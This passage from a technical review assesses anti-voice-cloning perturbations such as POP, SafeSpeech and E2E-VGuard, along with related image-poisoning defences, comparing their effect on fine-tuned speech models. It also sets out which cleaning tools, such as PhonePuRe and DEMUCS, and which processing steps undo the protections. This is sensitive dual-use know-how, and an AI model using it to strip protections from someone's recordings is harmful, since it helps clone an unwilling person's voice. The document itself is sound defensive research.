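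The experiment with five speakers supports the same conclusion for BERT-VITS2. The model learned the four clean voices while failing on the altered one, so the weights that the speakers share must have changed. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 616 clean recordings from five other people. For the speaker whose recordings they had altered, WER fell from 108.3% to 37.1%, making the speech easier to understand, but similarity to the speaker's voice also fell, from 0.221 to 0.126. They say the extra training overwrote that voice with those of the new speakers, so the result can't show how much of it the model had learned before.

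### Is a low loss what does the damage?

In the table, Fowl's noise, which raises the loss, produced almost the same MCD as the two error-minimising versions, although its WER was lower. This doesn't fit the explanation that a low loss causes the damage, because error-minimising noise should then do the most damage and noise that raises the loss should do little.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Fowl's method was designed to raise a classifier's loss, but the SafeSpeech paper doesn't fully explain how the method was adapted for speech. It emphasises targeted attacks, which push each item towards a chosen wrong answer, so this noise may not have raised the TTS model's loss.

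SafeSpeech's objective is better evidence. Its hiss terms tend to raise the reconstruction loss, yet adding them increased the trained model's mel cepstral distortion (MCD) from 10.7 to 14.8.

### Does the model simply copy the noise?

A model that copied SafeSpeech's altered recordings perfectly would produce recognisable speech with some noise in it. Listeners rated the naturalness of those recordings at 3.19 out of 5, and their speaker similarity to the originals was 0.859. Speech from a model trained on them scored only 1.07 for quality and 0.204 for similarity. Although listeners rated naturalness in one case and quality in the other, the gap is too large for copying to be the whole explanation.

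Copying the noise explains the damage even less well when the noise is optimised for the mel loss alone. Models trained with this noise produced fairly little background noise but still lost most of the words.

The misreading explanation fits this better. VITS's prior encoder has to predict the latent vectors from phonemes alone, and each altered recording has its own noise. If that noise shifts the latent vectors a lot, the same phoneme will be paired with quite different vectors in different recordings. The prior encoder may learn only a blurred average or a very wide range, leaving the decoder with vectors that match no particular speech sound. No measurement in the SafeSpeech paper confirms this, but it would explain how a model can train on understandable speech and still fail to produce intelligible words.

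There is some indirect evidence that the noise misleads trained models. When Zhang and colleagues gave the zero-shot model F5-TTS reference clips altered with SafeSpeech, its output's similarity to the speaker fell from 0.885 to 0.094. Since the model's weights did not change, the noise must have interfered with how the model used the recording.

### Poisoned fine-tuning of image generators

Image generators are a closer comparison for speech synthesis models than classifiers are. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture. DreamBooth fine-tunes such a model on a few photographs of one person. Each photograph comes with a prompt such as "a photo of sks person", where the rare word "sks" comes to stand for that person, much as a speaker's identity does in a TTS model.

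Most of the experiments use latent diffusion, in which an encoder first compresses the picture $x$ into latent values $z$. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to these values and penalises the model for predicting it wrongly:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|_2^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, and $c$ is the prompt. The model does not predict a class, and as with speech, a perturbation in the picture changes what the model learns to generate.

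Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, chose perturbations that raise this loss. Their best method alternates between training a surrogate and adjusting the noise, as Huang's does. They tested it on 50 people, with four photographs of each. Software failed to find a face in 63% of the generated images, compared with 7% after training on clean photographs. Where it did find one, similarity to the real person fell from 0.63 to 0.33. A simpler version, which fine-tunes the surrogate on clean photographs and then freezes it, did nearly as well, with no face found in 56% of the images.

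POP succeeds with noise that lowers the loss, but this approach doesn't work as well against every kind of generator. In *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared raising the loss with lowering it. Both spoiled attempts to edit a protected picture with an already trained model. For textual inversion, which trains the representation of one new word and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, they rated the loss-raising versions among the strongest methods and the loss-lowering ones the weakest.

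#### The encoder as the weak point

Xue and colleagues also looked for the part of the image model that the attack affects. After scaling pixels and latent values to be comparable, they found that the change in the latent values could be ten times as large as the change in the pixels. Decoding the altered latent values without the diffusion steps produced much the same defects as in the edited pictures. When they perturbed the latent values directly, with a budget nearly ten times larger, the model still predicted the noise reasonably well. Their attack also failed on a diffusion model that works directly on pixels and has no encoder.

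This is the best direct evidence for misreading in any generator, but most of it comes from editing, which involves no training. It also may not carry over to speech. DreamBooth normally leaves the image encoder frozen, so the encoder keeps misreading the altered pictures throughout training. VITS trains its posterior encoder along with the rest of the model, so that encoder might learn to compensate for the noise.

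#### Learning to correct an error

In *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*, Zheng, Liang and Wu (2023) propose another mechanism, in which the perturbation makes the model's predictions wrong and fine-tuning to remove the error makes the model worse.

A made-up example shows how this could happen in speech. Suppose a perturbation makes a TTS model put 2 units too much energy into one frequency band. Fine-tuning corrects this by lowering the model's output in that band by 2 units. When a user later supplies only text, the perturbation is gone but the correction remains, so the band is 2 units too quiet.

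If each recording causes a different error, the corrections may partly cancel. Zheng and colleagues therefore push the predictions for every picture towards the same target $T$, a busy, high-contrast pattern:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|s_\theta(z'_t, t) - T\|_2^2$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the model's prediction, and $z'_t$ comes from the altered image. With perturbations of at most 4/255, this method covered the generated images in chaotic patterns, while earlier methods marked only parts of them.

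SafeSpeech's hiss plays a similar role, since it gives every recording a common target. This may be why it does more damage than error-minimising noise, although the correction idea doesn't explain why error-minimising noise works at all. The choice of target also seems to matter a lot. Le and colleagues also tried targeted noise, but it barely worked, with a face missing from only 7% of images and a similarity of 0.57.

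#### Tying the person to the noise

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models* that fine-tuning ties the rare word to the noise instead of to the person. In CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a shared space, altered portraits were further from descriptions of a person than unaltered ones were, and CLIP was more likely to class them as "noise". Random noise of the same strength didn't harm training. The generated portraits also looked worse than the altered photographs the model had learned from, which is the same gap as in speech.

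They then tried to tie the noise to a separate phrase. They added "with t@j noisy pattern" to the training prompts for the person's photographs and "without t@j noisy pattern" to those for pictures of other people. When generating, they asked for the person without the pattern. This raised the identity score from −0.271 to 0.160, on a scale from −1 to 1, without cleaning the photographs. This suggests that the model could still learn the person's appearance from the photographs, but had associated the person's name with the noise instead.

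The experiment provides limited evidence. It covered only four people, and a different wording, "bhi noisy perturbation", gave an identity score of −0.494. In a separate comparison, models trained on clean photographs scored only −0.13, so it's unclear how well the score measures likeness. The method also steers generation away from "noisy, abstract" pictures, which may explain some of the improvement in quality.

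Still, the idea fits the experiment with five speakers, where the damage was limited to one speaker's identity. It also combines two of the four explanations, that the encoder extracts the wrong information from the recording and that the model then learns to produce what the encoder extracted whenever a user asks for that speaker.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Zhang and colleagues judged their fine-tuned models by the finished audio. The one loss curve in the SafeSpeech paper is for computing the perturbation on the surrogate, not for the trainer's fine-tuning. Their experiments therefore can't separate the explanations directly, but a few additional measurements could:

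- **Loss and weight changes.** Record each loss and the size of its gradient during fine-tuning, then measure how far the weights have moved. Low losses and small gradients from the start would support "little is left to learn". If the gradients are normal but the weights end up near where they began, conflicting updates are more likely.
- **Rebuilding and reading.** Pass a training recording through the fine-tuned VITS's posterior encoder and decoder, then have the same model read the transcript. If the rebuilt speech is clear and the speech from text is garbled, the fault lies in the link between text and latent vectors. If both are about as noisy as the recording, the model has copied the noise.
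- **Shifts in the latent vectors.** Encode clean and altered copies of a recording before and after fine-tuning, with random noise of equal loudness as a control. A much larger shift for the optimised noise would support misreading. Repeating the test after fine-tuning would show whether the encoder adapts.

A speech version of Liu's experiment would also help. The trainer could add an input label of "noisy" or "clean", mark the altered recordings as noisy, and include clean recordings of other people. After fine-tuning, the trainer would request the protected speaker's voice with the "clean" label. If the model reproduced that voice, it must have learned it from the altered recordings, so they would not be "unlearnable".

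## Does it work on models built around language models?

POP and SafeSpeech compute their noise mostly on VITS-type models, which represent speech as continuous latent vectors. Many newer TTS models instead contain a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, which generates speech as a sequence of discrete symbols called tokens. The older methods do less damage to these models, and the words in the generated speech often stay understandable. A later method, E2E-VGuard, does much more damage, partly by causing errors in the software that transcribes the recordings. However, it is often unclear how much of this damage happens during training.

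### How these models produce speech

A typical model of this kind has three parts:

1. A tokenizer cuts the audio into short frames, computes a vector for each frame and replaces it with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. The entry's number is the token.
2. A language model reads the text and predicts the tokens one after another.
3. A second module, often a diffusion or flow-matching model, turns the tokens into sound. It usually also receives information about the voice from a reference clip.

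The token sequences are short. Jin and colleagues list tokenizers with 25 and 12 frames per second for Qwen3-TTS, a model released in 2026, while VITS uses about 86 latent vectors per second.

In training, the language model learns to give each correct token $s_t$ a high probability, based on the text and the tokens before it:

$$L_{LM} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t},\ \text{text})$$

The language model is trained with a classification loss whose labels are codebook entries, so in this respect it resembles an image classifier more than VITS does. But unlike an image classifier's labels, these come from the recording, so perturbing the recording can change them.

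Choosing the nearest entry rounds small changes away. Suppose a one-dimensional codebook has entries at 0 and 1, and a frame has the value 0.3. Adding 0.1 leaves the token unchanged, but adding 0.25 switches it to the other entry. Noise that lowers the reconstruction loss of a VITS-type model won't necessarily cross such a boundary. If it does, the tokenizer can't learn to compensate, because fine-tuning normally leaves it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tokens their perturbations changed, which would have been useful and fairly simple to measure.

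They say the language model handles rhythm and meaning, and the second module handles timbre, the character of the voice. A perturbation could therefore spoil the voice and leave the words intact, or the reverse.

### The older methods on four newer models

Zhang and colleagues presented E2E-VGuard at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in 2025. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the four models below on recordings altered with their earlier methods, POP and SafeSpeech. Neither earlier method used any of these models as a surrogate, so the comparison tests whether the methods transfer to other models. The test isn't independent, because five of the nine authors also worked on POP and SafeSpeech, and the team had a new method to promote.

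The models learned the voice of one LibriTTS speaker, whose recordings Zhang and colleagues also use on their demo page. GPT-SoVITS combines a GPT-style language model with a VITS-based synthesizer. CosyVoice has its own language model and a flow-matching module, and the two Llasa models build on Llama 3, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. A speech recogniser supplied the transcripts. Each cell gives the word error rate (WER) in per cent, then speaker similarity (SIM):

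| Training recordings | GPT-SoVITS | CosyVoice | Llasa-1B | Llasa-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.4 / 0.685 | 4.3 / 0.700 | 3.2 / 0.643 | 7.4 / 0.643 |
| POP, fixed patch | 3.6 / 0.671 | 4.5 / 0.715 | 7.3 / 0.684 | 5.7 / 0.675 |
| POP, whole recording | 40.3 / 0.268 | 10.3 / 0.259 | 27.3 / 0.280 | 34.6 / 0.297 |
| SafeSpeech | 44.8 / 0.339 | 8.6 / 0.459 | 9.4 / 0.288 | 17.0 / 0.269 |
| AntiFake | 28.8 / 0.149 | 7.8 / 0.232 | 22.4 / 0.250 | 15.5 / 0.284 |

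The fixed patch had almost no effect. On three of the four models, the clone resembled the speaker slightly more than it did after training on clean recordings, presumably by chance.

Altering the whole recording with POP had a much larger effect, but SIM stayed just above 0.25 on all four models, so the cloning still succeeded by the group's own threshold. SafeSpeech failed most clearly on CosyVoice, where the cloned speech was easy to understand (WER 8.6%) and still fairly close to the speaker's voice (SIM 0.459).

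Whole-recording POP had a higher WER than the newer SafeSpeech on three of the four models, and a lower SIM on three of the four. SafeSpeech's hiss terms clearly added to the damage on BERT-VITS2, but these results show no sign that they help on models built around language models.

Even the successful results probably overstate the effect of the noise's design, because the comparison has no random-noise control. On BERT-VITS2, random noise alone had reduced similarity. The noise may also have caused transcription errors, which would raise WER. The original POP and SafeSpeech experiments ruled this out by using correct transcripts.

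Zhang and colleagues had reported a lower similarity for GPT-SoVITS in the SafeSpeech paper. They loaded the altered recordings into the tool's web interface, let Whisper transcribe them, and trained the language model for 50 passes and the synthesizer for 25. SIM was 0.25, right at the threshold, compared with 0.339 in the later experiment, which used the same numbers of passes. The later figure deserves more weight because the earlier one has no clean control to show how much the noise contributed and no WER to show whether the speech was understandable.

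### Shifting the voice and falsifying the transcript

E2E-VGuard doesn't try to lower or raise a TTS model's training loss. It alters a recording so that voice encoders extract the wrong voice and a speech recogniser writes down the wrong words. Zhang and colleagues classify it as an adversarial-example method for this reason. The perturbation minimises

$$L = L_{asr} + \alpha L_{fea} + \beta L_{psy}, \qquad \alpha = 500,\ \beta = 0.005,$$

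where $L_{psy}$ makes the noise harder to hear. The voice term is

$$L_{fea} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos\big(E_i(x), E_i(x')\big) + \cos\big(M(x), M(x')\big).$$

Here $x$ is the original recording, $x'$ is the altered one, each $E_i$ is a voice encoder and $M$ computes the MFCCs, the compact spectral features that WaveFuzz also disturbs. Lowering the cosine similarities pushes the altered recording's features away from the speaker's. Using several encoders makes the noise more likely to work on one the defender hasn't seen. The MFCC term is meant to change the tokens that the language model learns from.

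This is the untargeted version. A targeted version picks the least similar speaker from a database and pulls the features towards that person's voice.

The recogniser term, $L_{asr}$, is low when the recogniser gives a high probability to a false text the defender chose. Suppose someone says "the meeting starts at nine" and the recogniser transcribes it as "her garden was full of snow". The trainer then fine-tunes the model to produce the sounds of the first sentence when given the text of the second. Every recording has a different false text, so the errors don't add up to a consistent new pronunciation, and the model's link between text and sound deteriorates.

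Zhang and colleagues make the recogniser output readable false text rather than gibberish, which a trainer would be more likely to notice. They keep the false text about as long as the original because, if it were too short, the recogniser might transcribe the end of the recording correctly.

E2E-VGuard isn't clean-label in the usual sense, since changing the transcript lets the defender influence the label as well as the audio. The optimisation runs for 500 steps with the same limit of 8/255 as the older methods. On an NVIDIA 4090, a gaming graphics card, the untargeted version takes 98 seconds per recording and the targeted one takes 111. AntiFake took 203 seconds.

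### How well E2E-VGuard works

These are the results for the same speaker, again as WER and SIM:

| Fine-tuned model | Clean | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SoVITS | 3.4 / 0.685 | 66.5 / 0.123 | 94.8 / 0.284 |
| CosyVoice | 4.3 / 0.700 | 21.6 / 0.091 | 72.1 / 0.375 |
| Llasa-1B | 3.2 / 0.643 | 75.0 / 0.155 | 63.9 / 0.442 |
| Llasa-8B | 7.4 / 0.643 | 80.2 / 0.134 | 89.5 / 0.310 |
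| StyleTTS2 | 1.9 / 0.731 | 45.8 / 0.082 | 54.7 / 0.229 |
| VITS | 7.8 / 0.710 | 95.7 / 0.106 | 125.3 / 0.245 |

The untargeted version hid the voice on every model, with SIM far below the 0.25 threshold. The targeted version garbled more words on five of the six, but SIM stayed above the threshold on all four models built around language models. The untargeted version is therefore the better choice for someone who mainly fears impersonation, even though CosyVoice still produced mostly understandable speech.

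Four of these six models are not a strict test of transfer, because the defender had already optimised against part of each one. The encoders used to compute the noise include those of VITS, GPT-SoVITS, CosyVoice and StyleTTS2. The two Llasa models contributed no encoder, but the untargeted version still reduced their SIM to 0.155 and 0.134. These results are the best evidence in the table that the shift in voice features carries over to unfamiliar models.

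Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned VITS and GPT-SoVITS on recordings of several speakers from CMU ARCTIC, where WER averaged 103.0% and SIM averaged 0.144. In their listening study, 36 participants judged that the synthetic speech matched the intended sentence 50.9% of the time with the untargeted version, 8.3% with the targeted version, and 89.8% with whole-recording POP. However, each percentage is based on only three clips.

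### What the false transcripts add

A trainer can defeat the false transcripts by proofreading them, which is already a step in GPT-SoVITS's standard workflow. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-SoVITS on altered recordings with the correct text. They also tried leaving out parts of the method. The table shows the results for the untargeted version:

| Parts of the method | Transcripts | GPT-SoVITS | VITS |
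|---|---|---|---|
| All | recogniser | 66.5 / 0.123 | 95.7 / 0.106 |
| All | correct | 39.7 / 0.161 | – |
| No recogniser term | recogniser | 49.1 / 0.124 | 94.9 / 0.102 |
| No voice term | recogniser | 65.4 / 0.409 | 101.4 / 0.177 |

The second row corrects what looks like a labelling error. The paper attributes 39.7% and 0.161 to the targeted version, and 73.8% and 0.278 to the untargeted one. The similarity scores, 0.161 and 0.278, match the main results much better if the labels are swapped. The printed labels would also mean that correct transcripts made the untargeted version more damaging, which is hard to believe.

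Replacing the labels with correct transcripts lowers WER by 27 points for the untargeted version and 21 for the targeted one. More than half of the increase over clean recordings remains in both cases, so proofreading only partly repairs the clone. Similarity hardly changes, as expected if the voice term is responsible for it.

Removing the recogniser term had a similar effect on GPT-SoVITS, where WER fell by 17 points. It made little difference on VITS, because the voice term alone already made nearly every word wrong. The comparison probably understates what each part contributes, because the reduced versions seem to have dropped the masking term as well and their noise was 3 to 5 decibels louder.

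The choice of recogniser is a bigger uncertainty. In the main experiments, the noise targeted Wav2vec2, which the trainer apparently used too. Zhang and colleagues then tested six other recognisers, including four sizes of Whisper. The noise level differs between recognisers, which suggests that they computed new noise for each. With Whisper-large-v3, GPT-SoVITS had a WER of 66.5% and a SIM of 0.164. With CitriNet, a convolutional recogniser, SIM was 0.302, although Zhang and colleagues describe all the scores as below 0.25.

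These tests show that a defender can target many different recognisers, but not that noise made for one recogniser works against another. A real defender can't know which one a stranger will use. If that recogniser transcribes the audio correctly, the defence works only about as well as it did with correct transcripts.

### Commercial cloning services

Commercial services are a harder test because the defender cannot see the recogniser or the TTS model. The customer uploads audio and receives an identifier for the new voice, which they can use to synthesise any text. Zhang and colleagues tested E2E-VGuard on services from ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax. Average SIM fell from 0.689 with clean recordings to 0.203 with protected ones, and WER rose.

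This is strong evidence that the shift in voice features works on systems the defender can't inspect, but weaker evidence about poisoning, because the customer can't easily tell whether a service fine-tunes a model on the upload or only extracts and stores a description of the voice. The published comparison also covers only clean recordings and E2E-VGuard, so it doesn't show whether POP and SafeSpeech would have done better or worse than they did on the open models.

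### Damage from training or damage at use?

The same problem affects most of the results for open models. Of the six fine-tuned models, only VITS generates speech without a reference clip. The other five still need one after fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues don't report whether they supplied a clean clip or an altered one. If they used an altered clip, the scores combine errors learned during training with errors caused by the clip during synthesis.

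Some of the damage seems to happen when the models are used, rather than during training. AntiFake, which is meant for reference clips, lowered similarity more than either POP or SafeSpeech on three of the four models built around language models. Zhang and colleagues also trained the Llasa models only lightly, making two passes over about a hundred recordings with LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights frozen. It would be surprising if such light training accounted for all of the rise in Llasa-1B's WER from 3.2% to 75.0%.

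The test with correct transcripts suggests the opposite. Correcting the transcripts left the input audio unchanged but lowered GPT-SoVITS's WER by more than 20 points. That part of the damage must come from training, unless the reference clip's transcript, which GPT-SoVITS can also use, was corrected too.

Separating the two effects would take four tests per model, one for each combination of fine-tuning recordings (clean or altered) and the clip used to synthesise speech (clean or altered). Testing the same models without fine-tuning would also help. Zhang and colleagues ran such tests, but on ten other models.

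The distinction matters little to the speaker unless a clean clip of them exists, because if every available recording carries the noise, the clone fails either way. According to the tool's documentation, *GPT-SoVITS-WebUI*, five seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice without training, and in versions 3 and 4 the output follows the reference clip more than the training set. A trainer with one old, unaltered clip could therefore use it as the reference, or go back to the original weights and skip fine-tuning. With VITS, the trainer would need enough clean speech to fine-tune on. The assumption that no clean recordings exist is therefore much more fragile for the newer models.

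### Cloning without training

Altered clips also disrupt voice cloning when nobody fine-tunes the model. On seven models built around language models, Zhang and colleagues found that SafeSpeech lowered SIM from 0.497–0.674 to 0.144–0.339, but WER stayed below 24% on six of them. Untargeted E2E-VGuard brought SIM below 0.25 on all seven. For RVCBench, first released in February 2026, Jin and colleagues tested altered clips on 18 open models, including Qwen3-TTS, CosyVoice 2 and GLM-TTS. The two groups have no authors in common. SafeSpeech, with and without its perceptual terms, was generally the most disruptive method in RVCBench. Spark-TTS and MOSS-TTSD also did badly with ordinary noise, so their failures are poor evidence for any particular method.

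RVCBench has a stricter noise control than the group's own experiments. Jin and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, which is at least as strong on average as any perturbation capped at 8/255. They describe their version of POP as raising several of the surrogate's losses at once, whereas the original lowers only the reconstruction loss, so the scores reported for POP may belong to a different method. RVCBench also involves no fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether a model as recent as Qwen3-TTS would learn a voice from altered recordings.

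## Can the person training the model undo the damage?

A trainer can undo part of the damage by cleaning the recordings before fine-tuning. The cloned speech then becomes much easier to understand, but its resemblance to the speaker usually recovers less. The result depends heavily on the cleaning tool, and a newer tool has worked better than the ones SafeSpeech tested. Most of the evidence comes from people testing their own protection methods.

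### Removing the noise

Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of denoiser. Spectral gating estimates a noise threshold for each frequency band and turns down whatever falls below it. DEMUCS is a neural network that separates speech from background noise. They cleaned the altered recordings, fine-tuned a model on the result and measured its speech as before. Each cell gives the word error rate (WER) in per cent, then speaker similarity (SIM), which they did not report for POP:

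| Method and fine-tuned model | Clean recordings | Altered | Altered, then spectral gating | Altered, then neural denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POP, VITS | 25.7 / – | 109.6 / – | 83.4 / – | – |
| SafeSpeech, BERT-VITS2 | 24.0 / 0.604 | 99.6 / 0.204 | 69.3 / 0.233 | 57.3 / 0.284 |
| E2E-VGuard, VITS | 7.8 / 0.710 | 96.7 / 0.113 | 51.0 / 0.224 | 34.1 / 0.261 |
| E2E-VGuard, GPT-SoVITS | 3.4 / 0.685 | 69.1 / 0.074 | 32.0 / 0.251 | 23.1 / 0.243 |

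The neural denoiser reversed 56% to 70% of the increase in word error rate (WER), but only 20% to 28% of the loss in speaker similarity. That might reassure someone who mainly fears impersonation, because denoising did more to make the words intelligible again than to restore the likeness of the voice.

By the group's own threshold of 0.25, though, the SafeSpeech clone succeeded after DEMUCS, with a similarity (SIM) of 0.284. Zhang and colleagues describe this speech as dissimilar to the speaker and don't mention that it passes. E2E-VGuard's results fall on both sides of the threshold. Similarity can vary by about 0.05 between runs, so none of these results clearly shows whether the protection worked.

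Zhang and colleagues got POP's apparently strong WER of 83.4% when training only on the patch that carried the noise. Training the same model on random windows lowered the WER to 63.0% without any cleaning.

The proposed explanation for SafeSpeech's resilience is that denoising removes some of the speaker's vocal character along with the noise. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. A good control would be a model fine-tuned on clean recordings that had gone through the same denoiser. If that model also failed to reproduce the voice, the denoiser would be the cause, and a gentler one might make cloning work again. If it reproduced the voice, some of the perturbation must have survived denoising.

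Another approach is to search for the original recording, using scores for naturalness and speaker identity as a guide. After 50,000 queries on one recording protected by SafeSpeech, the speaker similarity (SIM) of speech from the zero-shot model FishSpeech rose from 0.168 to 0.252, still far below the 0.561 it reached with the original.

### Cleaning tools that restore the voice

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *De-AntiFake*, looked more closely at whether cleaning has to cost vocal detail. They tested three protections: AntiFake, AttackVC and VoiceGuard. All three are adversarial examples, not unlearnable ones, and Fan and colleagues gave the cleaned clips to six zero-shot cloning models without training any model on them. The table shows how often one speaker-verification system accepted the cloned speech as the real person, in per cent:

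| Protection | No cleaning | AudioPure | PhonePuRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 16.4 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| AttackVC | 10.8 | 77.7 | 86.1 |
| VoiceGuard | 3.9 | 71.2 | 83.0 |

AudioPure, the older tool, adds random noise to a recording and then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the perturbation. Too few diffusion steps leave the perturbation in place, and too many erase detail from the speech. Fan and colleagues examined the voice features that cloning models extract from cleaned clips. Features from different speakers had become more alike, and features from cleaned clips had become less like those from the unaltered originals, which supports the claim that cleaning removes vocal detail.

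PhonePuRe, which Fan and colleagues developed, adds a second stage that tries to restore the detail, using the phonemes spoken in the clip as a guide. It learned to do this from unprotected speech and cleaned copies of it, so it needed no protected recordings. In a listening test with 20 people, clones based on its output sounded more like the speaker than those based on the older tools' output. The loss of vocal detail therefore seems to be an avoidable weakness of particular tools.

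PhonePuRe needs a transcript of what the speaker said. This is easy to get with AntiFake, which doesn't change the words. E2E-VGuard causes transcription errors, so a trainer might have to transcribe the recordings by hand first. Fan and colleagues didn't test this.

### Cleaning the recordings and then training on them

In 2026, Liu, Dong and colleagues, in *SpeechShield*, ran the test that De-AntiFake leaves out. They cleaned recordings altered with SafeSpeech and other methods, then fine-tuned BERT-VITS2 on them. Two of their five cleaners, MDX23C and BS-RoFormer, are neural networks for separating sounds in a mix. SpeechShield is their own protection method, so they had an interest in showing that its rivals fail. The cells again give WER and SIM:

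| Cleaning tool | SafeSpeech | AntiFake | SpeechShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1–99.2 / 0.18–0.29 | 49.0 / 0.25 | 94.8 / 0.11 |
| Demucs v3 | 51.2 / 0.30 | 34.1 / 0.39 | 92.9 / 0.13 |
| AudioPure | 66.1 / 0.28 | 35.1 / 0.41 | 87.6 / 0.18 |
| MDX23C | 49.8 / 0.34 | 30.0 / 0.44 | 91.9 / 0.14 |
| BS-RoFormer | 57.7 / 0.32 | 29.9 / 0.48 | 92.9 / 0.11 |
| PhonePuRe | 45.5 / 0.39 | 24.8 / 0.51 | 71.2 / 0.27 |

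The first SafeSpeech cell contains ranges because Liu and colleagues tested the method with and without its perceptual terms and don't specify which version they cleaned. If they cleaned the version with those terms, SIM was already 0.29 before cleaning, and most of the tools barely changed it.

SafeSpeech's SIM was above 0.25 after every tool. PhonePuRe restored the clone best, but the model still got nearly half the words wrong. Liu and colleagues give no results for BERT-VITS2 fine-tuned on clean recordings. Compared with the clean results in SafeSpeech's own experiments, PhonePuRe reversed about 70% of the increase in WER but left the voice well short of a normal clone. It worked much better against AntiFake, returning WER almost to the clean level.

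These results also agree fairly well with SafeSpeech's test of DEMUCS, which gave a WER of 57.3% and a SIM of 0.284. The two sets of results differ more for AudioPure, where SafeSpeech reports a WER of 85.7% and a SIM of 0.227.

The SpeechShield paper contains an unexplained mismatch. In a preliminary experiment with one LibriTTS speaker, cleaning with Demucs v3 lowered SafeSpeech's WER from 91.2% to 31.9%, a far better recovery than the 51.2% in the table. A different speaker might explain some of the gap. The table's figure is safer to use, partly because it is closer to the result from SafeSpeech's developers.

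Two older filters, both standard statistical methods for reducing noise, undid less of the damage. SafeSpeech still had a WER of 62.2% and a SIM of 0.25 after Wiener filtering, and a WER of 91.3% and a SIM of 0.13 after Kalman filtering.

SpeechShield held up much better than SafeSpeech, but its perturbation is also much louder. Liu and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about −2.5 dB, which means that the perturbation has nearly twice the power of the speech. SafeSpeech's developers measured 16 to 18 dB for theirs. SpeechShield also differs in design. It distorts the harmonics that give a voice its character, which Liu and colleagues argue makes the perturbation hard to separate from the speech. The table can't show how much of SpeechShield's advantage comes from this design rather than from louder noise. Even so, PhonePuRe raised SpeechShield's SIM to 0.27, just above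 the threshold.

### Compression, filters and re-recording

A perturbation also has to survive ordinary processing, since websites often compress uploaded audio. In image classification, mild JPEG compression considerably weakened some kinds of noise. The speech methods have mostly done better in their developers' tests.

Zhang and colleagues tested SafeSpeech against eight kinds of processing, including MP3 compression, filtering, speed changes and resampling, which lowers the number of samples per second and then raises it again. WER stayed between 91% and 101%. SIM rose slightly above the threshold after MP3 compression (0.261) and after low-pass filtering (0.252), which removes high frequencies.

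POP's WER stayed at 88% or higher after 13 kinds of processing. Applying five of them together gave the lowest WER, and a low-pass filter alone gave 90.3%. But these tests again used VITS trained on the fixed patch, so they don't show how POP would do against compression and random windows together.

E2E-VGuard was more fragile, at least in how well it garbled the words. These are some of the results from Zhang and colleagues, taken from their table because the improvements quoted in their text are smaller:

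| Processing before fine-tuning | VITS | GPT-SoVITS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 / 0.113 | 69.1 / 0.074 |
| Resampling | 94.8 / 0.115 | 55.0 / 0.195 |
| Low-pass filter | 95.6 / 0.118 | 52.9 / 0.135 |
| MP3 compression | 82.4 / 0.125 | 41.9 / 0.154 |
| Mel inversion | 55.6 / 0.122 | 35.2 / 0.158 |

Mel inversion converts the audio to a mel-spectrogram and back, which discards fine detail in the waveform. It lowered word error rate (WER) more than any other processing tested, but speaker similarity (SIM) hardly changed on VITS and stayed well below 0.25 on GPT-SoVITS.

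This may be because the processing repaired the transcripts. GPT-SoVITS had a WER of 39.7% when the trainer supplied the correct text, and the results after MP3 compression and mel inversion are close to that. Checking the transcripts after each kind of processing would show whether this is the reason. MP3 compression may also be unusually effective here because it discards sounds masked by louder ones, and E2E-VGuard is designed to hide its noise among those sounds.

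Zhang and colleagues also played protected recordings through a laptop speaker in a quiet room, re-recorded them with two phones about a metre away, and fine-tuned GPT-SoVITS on the new recordings. Fine-tuning on the protected audio gave an average WER of 72.6% and a SIM of 0.068, compared with 16.8% and 0.485 for unprotected audio recorded in the same way.

That last pair of figures is the control missing from the denoising tests. Re-recording alone made the clone worse, since clean files had given 3.4% and 0.685, but the perturbation caused most of the damage. The test used only ten clips each time. SafeSpeech's live test doesn't measure the same thing, because it plays a perturbation into the room while a person speaks, rather than re-recording a protected file.

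### Changing how the model trains

Adversarial training restored most of the accuracy lost to every kind of noise in the earlier image experiments. For speech, Zhang and colleagues tried it on SafeSpeech at two strengths. During fine-tuning, the trainer adds noise of their own to the recordings, aiming to counteract the protection. The cells give WER and SIM for BERT-VITS2:

| Limit on the trainer's noise | SafeSpeech at 8/255 | SafeSpeech at 4/255 |
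|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 99.6 / 0.204 | 76.1 / 0.302 |
| 2/255 | 92.9 / 0.214 | 55.6 / 0.292 |
| 4/255 | 99.1 / 0.147 | 55.1 / 0.315 |
| 8/255 | 82.5 / 0.188 | 68.5 / 0.246 |
| 16/255 | 113.2 / 0.193 | 94.9 / 0.237 |

Adversarial training never brought the word error rate (WER) below 82.5% or speaker similarity (SIM) above the threshold when SafeSpeech used its normal perturbation strength of 8/255. It made the synthesized speech clearer when SafeSpeech used the quieter setting, but that setting had failed to prevent cloning even without adversarial training.

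The trainer's noise probably does some harm itself, because the strongest version made the output worse than no adversarial training at all. Fine-tuning on clean recordings with the same noise would have shown how much. In image classification, adversarial training adds noise that raises the loss the model is trained to lower. Here the noise instead raised SafeSpeech's own protection objective, which includes the terms that pull the output towards hiss. A trainer would have to know that objective, and BERT-VITS2 doesn't train on it. A more standard form of adversarial training might therefore still work better.

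A trainer can also use clean speech from other people. When Zhang and colleagues did this with their damaged five-speaker model, its speech became clearer but even less like the protected speaker's voice.

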